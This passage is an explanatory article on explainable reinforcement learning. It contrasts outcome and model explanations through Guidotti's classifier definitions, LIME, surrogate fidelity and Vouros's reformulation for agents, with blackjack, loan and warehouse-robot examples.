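# Outcome explanation and model explanation in explainable reinforcement learning

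## Reinforcement learning agents and what it means to explain one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the step was. Over many attempts, it learns to maximize its total reward. Such agents have beaten professional players at Go and poker, and engineers have tried the method on robots, traffic signals and medical treatment. The strongest agents usually choose their actions with a neural network, which nobody can read like a list of instructions. Explainable reinforcement learning aims to make such agents understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers in the field.

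An *outcome explanation* is an account of why an agent gave one particular output, usually an action in one state. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that brakes suddenly, perhaps because an animal was crossing the road or a sensor failed. A *model explanation* is an account of how the agent's decision-making works across all states. An inspector who must approve the car before anyone drives it needs this kind of explanation, because the inspector has to know how the car will behave on every road. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two terms for classifiers, which are programs that assign an input to a category, and *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023) adapted them for agents.

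*Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) lists six types of question people have about agents. Two of them, "How does the agent work?" and "Why did the agent do _?", match the pair above. The other four are about what the agent did or will do, why it did not do something else, what it would do if some event happened, and how to get it to act differently.

### States, actions and rewards

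Blackjack is small enough to show all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. The agent is the player, who draws cards and tries to finish closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The *state*, s, is the situation in which the agent must choose. It consists of the player's total, the dealer's visible card, and whether the player holds an ace that can still count as 11. Each of these is a *feature* of the state. The *action*, a, is either to take another card ("hit") or to stop ("stick"). The *reward*, r, is a single number that depends on the state and the action, for example 1 for a winning hand, −1 for a losing one, and 0 for every step before the end.

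A *transition* is the move from one state to the next. Transitions are usually partly random, so the theory uses p(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the next state is s′, given the state s and the action a. Given s and a, this probability does not depend on the earlier history. The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting of the field. This setting usually assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats as a simplification. A robot in a maze, for example, sees only what is in front of it, and doors in different places may look the same.

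A *policy*, π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may be deterministic, so that π(s) = a, or stochastic, in which case π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in s. An agent that follows its policy produces a *trajectory*, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …). The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its first state multiplied, at each step, by the policy's probability of the action, π(a | s), and the environment's probability of the next state, p(s′ | s, a). Because the outcome depends on the environment as well as the policy, losing one hand of cards is poor evidence of a bad policy.

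Comparing policies takes a score for everything that follows from a starting point. The usual score is the *discounted return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does better by finishing sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The goal of learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

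The *Q-value* applies the same score to a single choice:

Q(s, a) = E[G | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

The E denotes an average over everything that might happen if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent that acts on its Q-values picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Q-learning, a standard method for learning these values, updates an estimate after each step. It adds the reward just received to γ times the highest Q-value available in the new state, then moves the old estimate slightly towards that sum. Other methods adjust the policy directly and may never compute Q-values, so explanations based on Q-values do not apply to every agent.

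Unlike a classifier, whose answer is immediately right or wrong, an agent changes the states it will face next when it acts, and the reward that justifies an action may come many steps later. Bekkemoen concludes that methods made for classifiers can give the immediate reasons for an agent's action but cannot explain its place in a sequence.

A Q-value estimates future reward, but it explains little about why an agent chose an action. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, call it a bottleneck because it measures how good an action is but leaves out how or why. Their proof uses a decision problem in which the agent first goes up or down, and on either branch the better second move earns 2 and the worse one earns 1. Both first moves therefore have a Q-value of 2, so nobody can tell from those numbers which branch the agent will take. They conclude that no method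 can reliably work out which future a trained agent is heading for from its Q-values alone. Someone who can also run the agent and watch it has more information, but Yau and colleagues point out that the future in a simulation may differ from the one that shaped the Q-values during training, for example because the training environment was different.

### Why a neural-network policy is opaque

For blackjack, a policy can be a table with a few hundred rows, one for each state. Anyone can look up what the agent will do with a total of 16 against a dealer's 10. Such a table is impossible when the state is a camera image or a set of continuous sensor readings, because the agent will hardly ever meet the same state twice. Designers then use a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes the features of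 the state as input and outputs Q-values or action probabilities. Training adjusts the weights until the agent's actions earn a high return.

Vouros attributes the difficulty to those weights. Older systems held their knowledge in explicit form, and people could follow their reasoning. A deep network holds its knowledge as weights in hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, and Vouros stresses that neither the users of such a system nor the engineers who build it can still follow its reasoning. Even someone with a copy of every weight, who can calculate exactly what the agent will do in any given state and check each multiplication, lacks a statement such as "it sticks on 17 or more". No single weight corresponds to such a rule, and each weight affects the output in a great many states.

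Bekkemoen applies the common term "black box" to a system whose internal mechanisms people either cannot understand or cannot access, since they may be secret. The distinction matters in practice because some explanation methods require access to the inside of the network, while others only require feeding it states and recording its actions.

Readability is also a matter of degree. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, is the standard example of a policy that people can read. But Bekkemoen notes that in complex environments, such trees may grow too deep, and lists of rules too long, for anyone to understand. A table with a million rows is also too large to understand as a whole, even though each row is simple.

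### The vocabulary of explanation

Researchers classify explanations by scope. A *local* explanation covers one state and its surroundings, and a *global* one covers the whole policy. The boundary between them is imprecise, because Bekkemoen describes a local method as giving reasons that carry over to "a few states" and nobody has specified how many that is. Outcome explanations are usually local and model explanations usually global, but "local" and "global" describe how far an explanation reaches, while "outcome" and "model" describe what it explains. Puiutta and Veith (2020) write in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that global explanations lead people to trust a model and local ones lead them to trust a single decision. They take this claim from the wider machine learning literature, and for reinforcement learning agents it is better treated as a reasonable expectation than as a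 finding.

A second division is by the explanation's origin. A policy is *interpretable by design* if people can read it directly, as with a short decision tree or a few rules; many papers call this "intrinsic". A *post-hoc* explanation is produced for an already trained model that people cannot read directly. In 2026, Rajapakse and colleagues still described these two divisions, by scope and by origin, as a common way to organize the field.

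The advantage of reading a policy directly is that the explanation cannot misdescribe the policy, because it is the policy. A post-hoc explanation might misdescribe it, which is easiest to see with a *surrogate*, a simpler, readable model trained to imitate an opaque one. To build a surrogate, a researcher runs the trained agent, records the states it meets and the actions it takes, and fits a model such as a decision tree to those records. People then use the tree instead of the network to understand how the agent decides.

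How well it stands in is its *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates:

fidelity = (tested states in which both choose the same action) / (all tested states)

A tree that matches the network in 950 of 1,000 tested states has a fidelity of 95%. Guidotti and colleagues describe fidelity as calculated in the same way as accuracy, but with the black box's answers in place of the correct ones. This makes a difference whenever the agent plays badly. Suppose a blackjack agent has wrongly learned to stick on 11, where another card can only help. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would also stick on 11, while one that hits would play better but represent the agent less faithfully.

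Fidelity can cover the whole policy or only part of it. Vouros uses the term "local fidelity" when a surrogate has to match the agent only near the case being explained. Both forms count matching outputs, and two models can agree on every tested state while computing their outputs differently.

### Two words with a second meaning

"Model" is the more confusing of the two terms. In "model explanation", it means the learned decision-maker, which turns states into actions. In most writing on reinforcement learning, it means an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities and rewards, which an agent can use to work out where its actions would lead. Murphy, like the field at large, uses "model-based" for methods that first learn such an estimate and then compute a policy from it, and "model-free" for methods that do without one. A model-free agent still has a model in the sense of "model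 explanation", since it has a policy. Conversely, Bekkemoen marks some methods as using "model information", meaning that they draw on the transition and reward functions, but they may well do so to explain a single action.

The term "outcome" comes from classification, where it is the category that the classifier assigns. For an agent, it is the output, normally the chosen action. Some papers on agents instead use the word in its everyday sense, to mean what happens afterwards. Yau and colleagues explain behaviour through "intended outcomes", the events that the agent has learned to expect from an action. In one example, they compare two blackjack agents, one well trained and one that had learned from a small, fixed stock of past play. They map the states that each agent expects to reach if it hits when the player holds 7 and the dealer shows 5. The poorly trained agent gives too much weight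 to going bust, so it tends to stick early.

They use "outcome" to mean going bust, whereas in "outcome explanation" it means the decision to stick. Their account of that decision is still an outcome explanation because it explains one action in one state, even though it does so by citing future consequences.

### A warehouse robot

A hypothetical warehouse robot illustrates both kinds of explanation. It carries parcels and observes two features, its battery (low or high) and the aisle ahead (clear or blocked). It can either deliver the parcel or go and charge. The numbers below are invented to specify the robot's behaviour exactly and don't come from a trained agent.

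| Battery | Aisle | Q-value of delivering | Q-value of charging | Action chosen | Share of time in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Clear | −3 | 3 | Charge | 33% |
| Low | Blocked | −6 | 2 | Charge | 5% |
| High | Clear | 8 | 5 | Deliver | 60% |
| High | Blocked | 1 | 3 | Charge | 2% |

In every state, the robot takes the action with the higher Q-value. Suppose a worker sees it turn away from a clear aisle and head for the charger, and asks why. An outcome explanation would be "It went to charge because its battery was low. With a high battery in the same clear aisle, it would have delivered."

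The warehouse manager asks how the robot decides what to do in general, rather than on a particular trip. A model explanation would be that the robot delivers when the battery is high and the aisle is clear, and charges in every other state.

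## The original definitions, written for classifiers

Guidotti and colleagues wrote their definitions for classifiers, such as a bank's program that takes an applicant's details and labels the application "grant" or "deny". The label on one application doesn't affect the next application, so the definitions don't cover sequences of decisions or future reward.

### The demand for explanations

The main demand they cite is legal and comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. They say it introduces a right to "meaningful explanations of the logic involved" in automated decisions, though legal scholars disagreed about its scope. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018), from the same research group, quotes the right as one to "meaningful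 information" and adds that it covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

Neither wording makes clear which kind of explanation the law requires. "The logic involved" suggests the logic of the whole program, but someone who was refused a loan mostly wants the reason for that refusal. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) cite the same clause and choose to explain single decisions. They assume that an explanation interests a user if it clarifies a decision about that user.

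Companies have a different need, because they may be liable for every decision their product makes. Explanations of single decisions may not be enough for them, as in credit scoring. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had credit scores that differed by at least 50 points between three major US credit bureaus. They suggest that the scoring systems either have different hidden biases or are highly arbitrary, and explaining one person's score would hardly show which of these is true.

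Guidotti and colleagues also remark that machine learning researchers mostly described how black boxes work, while data mining researchers were more interested in explaining decisions, even without understanding the system in general. They give no count of papers to support this, and their own reference list contains exceptions. For example, DecText, which appeared at a data mining conference in 2002, fits a decision tree to a whole neural network.

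### Four problems

Guidotti and colleagues sort the field into four problems. Three of them involve reconstructing an explanation for an existing black box: model explanation, outcome explanation and *inspection*. Inspection shows some property of the black box, such as how much its output changes when one feature changes.

The remaining problem, *transparent box design*, is to train a readable model from the start instead of explaining a black box. For example, a bank might use a short decision tree to make its loan decisions. The whole tree explains the model, and an applicant's path through it explains that applicant's outcome.

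Pedreschi and colleagues make the main distinction slightly differently. Their "explanation by design" covers all cases where the people who train a model also have to explain it. Someone who trains a neural network and then fits a tree to it is doing explanation by design by their definition, but model explanation by the survey's. Their harder case is a black box that someone else built, whose training data and internals are usually unknown.

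### The two definitions in symbols

Let b be the black box, a function that takes a record x and returns a label. Let D be a dataset of records with their labels. In the preprint of their survey, Guidotti and colleagues define model explanation (Definition 1) by two equations:

f(b, D) = c_g

ε_g(c_g) = E

In other words, the task is to find a procedure f that takes the black box b and a dataset and returns a comprehensible global predictor c_g that imitates b. An "explanator", ε_g, must then turn c_g into a set of explanations E that people can understand. In the terms used so far, c_g is a surrogate for the whole black box.

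Outcome explanation (Definition 2) has the same first step with a local surrogate, c_l, in place of the global one:

f(b, D) = c_l

ε_l(b, c_l, x) = e

The definitions differ in their explanators. The global explanator takes only the surrogate and returns a set of explanations. The local explanator takes the black box, the local surrogate and a single record x, and returns one explanation e for that record.

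Definition 2 has an odd feature in this form. The procedure f never receives x, so it has to produce the local surrogate before anyone has said which record it should be local to. Guidotti and colleagues corrected this in the journal version of August 2018, where they rewrote all four definitions:

| Problem | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | c_g = f(b, D), E = ε_g(c_g) | c_g = f(b, X), E = ε_g(c_g, X) |
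| Outcome explanation | c_l = f(b, D), e = ε_l(b, c_l, x) | c_l = f(b, x), e = ε_l(c_l, x) |
| Inspection | v = f(b, D) | r = f(b, X) |
| Transparent box design | c = L(D) | Learn a readable c from D |

X stands for records that need not come with correct labels, v and r for a visual or textual display, and L for a learning method. In the journal version, f builds a new local surrogate for each record, which is how the best-known methods work. X may even be empty, since f can generate its own records and label them with the black box. In both versions, the main difference is that an outcome explanation depends on a particular record x and a model explanation does not.

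### A loan refusal

*Local Rule-Based Explanations* gives the example of a 22-year-old with no job and no car who applies to a bank for a loan of 10,000. The bank's program, b, rejects the application.

For a model explanation, the bank could run b on 1,000 past applications, record the answers and fit a decision tree, c_g, to them. The explanator then reads the rules off the tree. An invented set E that fits the paper's example would be:

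- Without a job, an applicant gets the loan only if they are over 25 and ask for at most 5,000.
- With a job and a car, an applicant gets the loan.
- With a job but no car, an applicant gets at most 5,000.

These rules cover every possible applicant, and nobody needs to know about the 22-year-old to write them down.

For an outcome explanation, the bank could use LORE, the method the paper introduces. LORE generates artificial applicants who resemble the real one, aiming for a balance between those b refuses and those it accepts. It fits a decision tree, c_l, to this neighbourhood and follows the real applicant's path through it. In the paper's example, the path gives the rule "age at most 25, no job, amount over 5,000: deny". LORE also returns counterfactuals, which are small changes that would reverse the decision. This applicant would have got the loan if they had been over 25 and asked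 for at most 5,000, or if they had worked as a clerk and had a car.

In this example the global rules would have given the same reasons, but that is not guaranteed. Definition 1 sets no minimum fidelity. Even if the global tree has a fidelity of 95%, this applicant may be among the 5% on whom it disagrees with b. The tree would then give reasons for granting a loan that the bank refused. A local surrogate is less likely to disagree with b about this applicant because LORE fits it only to similar cases. Like earlier local methods, LORE relies on the idea that the boundary between "grant" and "deny" is probably simple in any one neighbourhood, even if it is very complicated overall. However, the formal definition given by Guidotti and colleagues only requires the rule to agree with the surrogate, so the rule explains b's decision only as far as the surrogate imitates b well around that applicant.

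### LIME, the standard local surrogate

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the method that others in this group usually compare themselves with. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier that a researcher can query, whatever is inside. To explain why a classifier gave a text a certain label, LIME works as follows:

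1. It represents the text as a list of the words that are present.
2. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of the words removed.
3. It asks the classifier for the probability of the label on every copy.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts those probabilities from the words present, using only a small number of words.

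The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. A large positive coefficient means that the word greatly raised the classifier's probability for the label, and a negative one means that the word lowered it. For images, LIME uses patches of similar pixels instead of words and greys them out instead of deleting them.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (b(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

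The sum runs over the altered copies. For each copy z, b(z) is the black box's probability and g(z′) is the simple model's prediction from z′, the list of which words are present. The weight is π(z) = exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For text, it limits g to K words by being infinite if g uses more than K and zero otherwise. On a laptop, with 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest that combined 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

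Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of the test posts. But for one post, LIME showed that the decision rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the "Atheism" class, so the classifier had learned a pattern in this collection that would not help it elsewhere.

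Guidotti and colleagues list LIME as a method for outcome explanation, though it matches the intent of Definition 2 more closely than its wording. In the definition, the surrogate takes the same records as the black box and returns the same kind of label, but LIME's linear model takes a list of present and absent words. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that it can also output any real number, even when it is supposed to predict a probability. Forcing its output to lie between 0 and 1 would fix that but make its coefficients harder to interpret.

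*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies LIME's random sampling of copies as a source of uncertainty in its explanations. A function should return the same surrogate every time for the same black box and record, but two runs of LIME may return different ones. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise because it gives distant copies little weight. They concede that a linear model may be unfaithful where the black box is highly non-linear even close to the record, and that the method cannot explain some behaviour at all. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain why, because the tone covers the whole picture.

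### Explanations without a surrogate

Many methods do not produce a model that imitates the black box. A feature attribution for the refused applicant might consist of three numbers: no job 0.5, amount 0.3, age 0.2. These numbers assign no label to any other applicant, so nobody can count how often they agree with the bank's program. LIME's coefficients may look the same, but they belong to a model that anyone can run. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) separates the two for this reason. It describes LIME as a "proxy model", which researchers can run and score for faithfulness, and puts saliency maps, which only highlight the most relevant parts of a computation, in a separate group.

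On a strict reading, then, a bare attribution fails Definition 2. Guidotti and colleagues still include many saliency methods under outcome explanation, and to make them fit they call the map itself a "comprehensible local predictor". This stretches the word "predictor" too far, because they describe a predictor as something that yields a decision for a record, which a map of important pixels does not do.

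In the LORE paper, Guidotti and colleagues define outcome explanation more loosely, as finding an explanation of b(x) in a form that people can interpret. They introduce the surrogate in a separate definition, as one way to find such an explanation. A bare attribution meets the looser definition, but so does a false one, because the definition does not require the explanation to match the black box in any respect. Requiring a surrogate excludes many useful methods but makes explanations testable.

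*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes another way to test an attribution, which is to remove the supposedly important features one at a time and record how much the black box's performance drops. The result is a correlation between −1 and 1, and a high value means that the features with high scores mattered. This test also has a weakness, because a record with features removed may be unlike anything the black box was trained on. Guidotti and colleagues raise a similar concern about surrogates that learn from randomly altered images or text, since changes too small for people to notice can change a neural network's output.

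It is harder to say whether a representative example satisfies the definitions. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it also refused a 23-year-old without a job who had asked for 9,000. This example alone doesn't predict anything. A set of examples can predict labels if it comes with a rule such as "give each new applicant the label of the most similar example". One method in the survey, by Bien and Tibshirani, classifies handwritten digits in roughly this way, by assigning each image the label of a typical digit. Guidotti and colleagues file it under transparent box design, because the classifier itself uses the examples to assign labels. So an example can satisfy the definitions as part of a classifier, but a single example given as the reason for a refusal satisfies neither Definition 1 nor the strict form of Definition 2.

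### What is left for inspection

Definition 3 requires only a display of some property of the black box. According to Guidotti and colleagues, inspection differs from model explanation mainly in that it needs no global surrogate. A standard example is the partial dependence plot, which shows how the output changes as one feature varies. The bank could plot the chance of approval against the amount requested. The manager could then see that large requests are less likely to be approved, but nobody could use the plot to work out the decision on a particular applicant. Another example is searching for the input that most strongly activates a certain neuron, to find out what that neuron responds to.

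If saliency maps count as outcome explanations, however, inspection is no longer the only category with methods that lack a surrogate. In their survey, Guidotti and colleagues put Integrated Gradients under inspection and DeepLIFT under outcome explanation, although both credit a network's prediction to its input features and Gilpin and colleagues name them together as saliency techniques. The survey lists VisualBackProp, a tool first made for debugging the networks that steer self-driving cars, under both categories. It puts TreeView under inspection even though TreeView ends by showing a surrogate decision tree. Guidotti and colleagues admit that some methods could go in either category, and describe inspection as "somehow in the middle", depending on each paper's motivation.

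Part of the trouble is that their definition of inspection covers both displays of how inputs relate to outputs and displays of what is inside the network. Gilpin and colleagues make that contrast their main division, asking either why a particular input leads to a particular output or what information the network contains. Studies of single neurons clearly belong under the second question. But LIME and a decision tree for the whole network both fall under the first, so the division doesn't distinguish outcome explanation from model explanation.

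### Model explanation and global explanation

Bodria and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2018 survey, present their work as an extension of it. They simplify the old scheme, saying that global explainers achieve model explanation and local explainers achieve outcome explanation, and leave out the formal treatment of surrogates and explanators. Their own taxonomy classifies methods by whether they are readable by design or post-hoc, global or local, and applicable to any black box or only one type. It has no category for inspection, though they mention inspection when describing the 2018 scheme. Instead, they group methods by the form of the explanation, such as feature importances, rules, examples or counterfactuals, whether or not the method uses a surrogate.

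In this newer usage, "global" covers everything that "model explanation" did in 2018, and more. Bodria and colleagues also apply the label to models that are readable by design, which the 2018 scheme classed separately as transparent box design. A global explanation may also give only part of a model's logic. The bank's approval curve is global because it summarizes the program's behaviour over all applicants, but it is not a model explanation by Definition 1 because it cannot stand in for the program. The same is true of the explained predictions that SP-LIME, proposed by Ribeiro and colleagues, selects to represent a whole classifier.

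Under the newer labels, a method can also have both scopes. Bodria and colleagues label SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features that produced it, as both global and local. For the refused applicant, SHAP would give each feature's contribution to the refusal. Averaging the size of these contributions over all applicants gives a global ranking of features. The manager might learn from this ranking that employment matters most, but would still not have a rule for deciding who gets a loan.

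## The definitions carried over to agents

The classifier definitions of Guidotti and colleagues leave out the links between decisions. These links matter for the warehouse robot because it charges now so that it can deliver later. The definitions also leave out purpose, although people watching an agent often want to know what it is trying to achieve. And they assume a single black box b, whereas an agent may contain several learned models: a policy, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of how the environment will change, and sometimes an estimate of the reward itself. A decision tree that imitates the robot's policy would not show the robot's prediction of how fast its battery will drain.

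Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that explanations of an agent should explain a whole trajectory. They compared a classifier with agents built on language models, which complete tasks in many steps. For the classifier, LIME and SHAP ranked the features consistently (rank correlation 0.86). For the agents, these methods showed which broad traits, such as recovering from errors, were associated with success over many runs, but they could not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular failed run. A language model that checked the full record of each run against a list of faults did better. It found, for example, that agents lost track of the state of their task 2.7 times as often in failed runs.

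This evidence against feature attribution is weaker than it looks, because the attributions concerned the success of whole runs rather than single actions. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that attributions for each step can be informative, provided they are presented with the agent's state and available options.

### The parts of the reformulation

Vouros starts from two models inside the agent, the policy π_θ and the reward function r_φ, where θ and φ stand for their adjustable numbers. For a neural-network policy, θ is the network's weights. For a simple reward function, φ may be a short list of weights on things people can recognize. Suppose the warehouse robot gets 10 points for each parcel it delivers, loses 1 each minute and loses 20 each time its battery runs out. Then φ = (10, −1, −20). These numbers, like the robot's Q-values, are invented for illustration.

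Engineers often write the reward function themselves, so they already know φ. But an agent that learns from human demonstrations may have to estimate what the demonstrators wanted, and in that case φ is learned too.

The function f exposes some part of these models, and Vouros calls it a "window" on them. It may return Q-values, the importance of each feature, simulated runs of the policy or raw weights. For the robot, f(θ) could be the eight Q-values in its table and f(φ) the three reward weights. This f differs from the one in the classifier definitions, which was the procedure that built the surrogate.

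What the agent does in return is its *response*, σ. This may be an action, a trajectory or a *skill*, which is a reusable way of behaving that governs many actions, such as "drive to the charger". Two further terms describe how closely and how widely someone looks at a response:

- *Granularity* is the level of detail. Single actions are fine-grained, trajectories are coarser, and skills are coarser still.
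- *Scale* is the extent in time or space. An observer may consider one minute of the robot's work or a whole day, and one aisle or the entire warehouse.

Granularity and scale can vary separately. For example, a log of every turn of the robot's wheels over a year has fine granularity and a very large scale.

An explanation also has to select features, and Vouros distinguishes two ways of leaving some out. The first is to project a response onto fewer dimensions without changing it, as when someone draws an aircraft's path on a flat map and ignores its altitude, or plots the robot's trips against battery level alone. The second is to hide a feature from the agent, for example by covering the robot's aisle sensor. This experiment may change what the agent does, and so reveals how much its response depends on that feature.

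Explanations are meant to improve a person's model of the agent, which Vouros writes as P(σ | f(θ), f(φ); E). This is the probability the person assigns to the agent giving response σ in environment E, given what they understand of its policy and objectives. Vouros has in mind operators, such as air traffic controllers, who must decide when to trust an agent and when to take over.

### The three problems in symbols

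Vouros separates the content of an explanation from its presentation. An interpretable model, c, supplies the content, and an "explanation logic", ε, turns it into something people can take in, such as a sentence or a picture. The result is the explanation X. With these parts he redefines three of the four problems:

| Problem | Source of the content | What people receive |
|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | c_g(f(θ), f(φ); E) | X, from ε_g(c_g) |
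| Outcome explanation | c_l(f(θ), f(φ), s_t; E) | X, from ε_l(c_l, s_t) |
| Model inspection | f(θ), f(φ) or both | r = R(f(θ), f(φ); E) |

A model explanation is a global account of the agent's behaviour in E, drawn from an interpretable model of its policy and objectives. An outcome explanation is a local account whose interpretable model and explanation logic both take the current state s_t as an input. Model inspection needs no interpretable model. R displays elements or properties of the agent's models, which may not help anyone understand the agent's policy, objectives or responses.

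The main contrast, between outcome and model explanation, carries over from the classifier definitions, with s_t replacing the record x. The definitions for agents add the environment E, which limits the claims an explanation can support. For example, "the robot's battery rarely runs out" may be true in a warehouse with a charger in every aisle and false in one with a single charger by the door, even if θ and φ are identical.

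Guidotti and colleagues required the surrogate to imitate the black box, but Vouros's definitions also omit this requirement. Vouros mentions fidelity only beforehand, as a desirable property of an interpretable model that is separate from the agent. On a literal reading of the definitions, a simple decision tree would satisfy them even if it were wrong about the robot in every state, so they are better read with the earlier requirement included.

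Vouros turns the fourth problem, transparent box design, into the *interpretable box design* paradigm. It covers agents in which a readable model replaces one of the opaque models, as well as readable models trained with the agent as a teacher. Guidotti and colleagues treated training a readable model this way as the standard method of model explanation. In Vouros's scheme, a tree fitted to a network belongs to interpretable box design because of how it was built and to model explanation because of what it explains.

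### Policy and objectives, global and local

Vouros then splits both kinds of explanation according to whether they concern the policy or the objectives, which gives four cells. The formulas change only in their inputs. An explanation of objectives uses f(φ), and one of the policy uses f(θ), with f(φ) as an optional extra. For the warehouse robot, taking low battery and clear aisle as s_t, the cells could read as follows:

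| | Policy | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| **Global** | It delivers when the battery is high and the aisle is clear, and charges in every other state. | A parcel is worth ten minutes of its time, and running flat costs as much as two parcels earn. |
| **Local** | It went to charge because its battery was low. With a high battery, it would have delivered. | Here, delivering carried a 40% risk of running flat. That is an expected loss of 8 points, against an expected gain of 6 from the parcel. |

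Inspection lies outside the grid. For the robot, it might involve a chart of the eight Q-values, or a display of which parts of its network become active when the battery is low. With only four states, anyone could work out the whole policy from the chart by picking the larger number in each row. A similar chart for an agent with millions of states would not make its policy clear, so whether a display also serves as an explanation depends partly on the size of the problem.

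The objectives column is useful because the robot's policy may not serve its objectives well. If a manager disagrees with the global policy, the weights may be wrong, perhaps because a flat battery matters far more than two parcels. Or the weights may be right, but the robot may have learned a poor way of pursuing the objectives. These problems need different fixes, and the manager could not tell them apart from the policy column alone.

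Few researchers have worked on explaining objectives, however. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, pooled the papers from three surveys and counted 3 that explain objectives, against 192 that explain policies. One of the few methods Vouros lists for explaining objectives, the "intended outcomes" of Yau and colleagues, also fits badly. He classifies it as a global explanation of objectives, but by his own formulas it is a local explanation of a response. Its maps explain one action in one state, and they come from the agent's experience and Q-values rather than from φ.

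The grid also has no row or column for the agent's beliefs about its environment. If the robot plans its trips with a wrong estimate of how fast the battery drains, its objectives may be sound and its policy may follow sensibly from that estimate. E stands for the environment itself, not the robot's estimate of it. The definitions allow f to expose the estimate, so inspection can display it, but an explanation that traces the robot's behavior to the wrong estimate has no cell of its own.

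### How long can an outcome be?

For Vouros, an outcome is an action or skill that an agent applies in s_t, or any trajectory that is in s_t at time t. He says outcome explanation always concerns fine granularity and small scale, but he sets no limit on either. Elsewhere he describes trajectories as coarser than actions. He leaves granularity and scale out of the formulas to keep the notation simple, so the formula for an outcome explanation is the same for a trajectory of two steps as for one of two thousand.

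At some length, a trajectory might seem to turn into a description of the policy. There is a mathematical result behind this intuition. Let ρ(s, a) be how often the agent is in state s and takes action a, with later steps counting for less. Then

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′)

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. As *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, following a theorem by Syed and colleagues, this policy is the only one that produces those frequencies, as long as the starting states and transition probabilities stay fixed. Complete knowledge of what an agent does, and how often, is then complete knowledge of its policy.

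The result depends on the agent visiting every state. A proof in *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) excludes states the policy never visits, because the policy could do anything there without changing the record. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) notes that in practice records are finite, so in a large environment most state-action pairs never appear in them.

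Even with only four states, the robot can take a while to visit them all. It spends only 2% of its time with a high battery in front of a blocked aisle. If the state at each decision were drawn independently according to the shares in the robot's table, a record of 10 decisions would have an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of missing that state, and a record of 100 would still have a 13% chance. Someone who had watched only the usual cycle of charging and delivering could not say what the robot does with a high battery in front of a blocked aisle.

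A trajectory's coverage of states matters more than its length. A short trajectory can show the whole policy of an agent with few states, while a driving agent could run for years without encountering some of the most important situations.

A better test is whether the explanation still holds when the starting state changes. "It charged first, then made two deliveries, because it began with a low battery" explains a trajectory of three actions, and it stops being true if the robot begins with a high battery. It is therefore an outcome explanation, and it would still be one if the trajectory had a hundred actions. "It delivers only when the battery is high and the aisle is clear" holds for any starting state, so it is a model explanation. This test follows the formulas, in which s_t is the only input that distinguishes the two problems, and it doesn't need the vague condition about small scale.

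Vouros's survey follows no consistent rule in classifying methods that describe a limited stretch of the future from a particular state. A method by van der Waa and colleagues answers a user who asks why the agent took one action instead of another. It simulates the agent's policy and an alternative based on the user's suggestion, both from just before the state in question, and describes how the consequences differ. A method by Fukuchi and colleagues simulates the agent's next few steps from its current state and describes the resulting change in words that a human instructor used during training. The survey files the first under policy explanation and the second under outcome explanation. Saulières avoids the problem by treating sequences as a separate target of explanation.

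Skills raise a similar difficulty. Explaining why the robot chose the skill "drive to the charger" in s_t is outcome explanation. But the skill is itself a small policy, with its own rule for turning left or right at each junction, so explaining how it works in every state is model explanation on a smaller scale.

### Model explanations without an interpretable model

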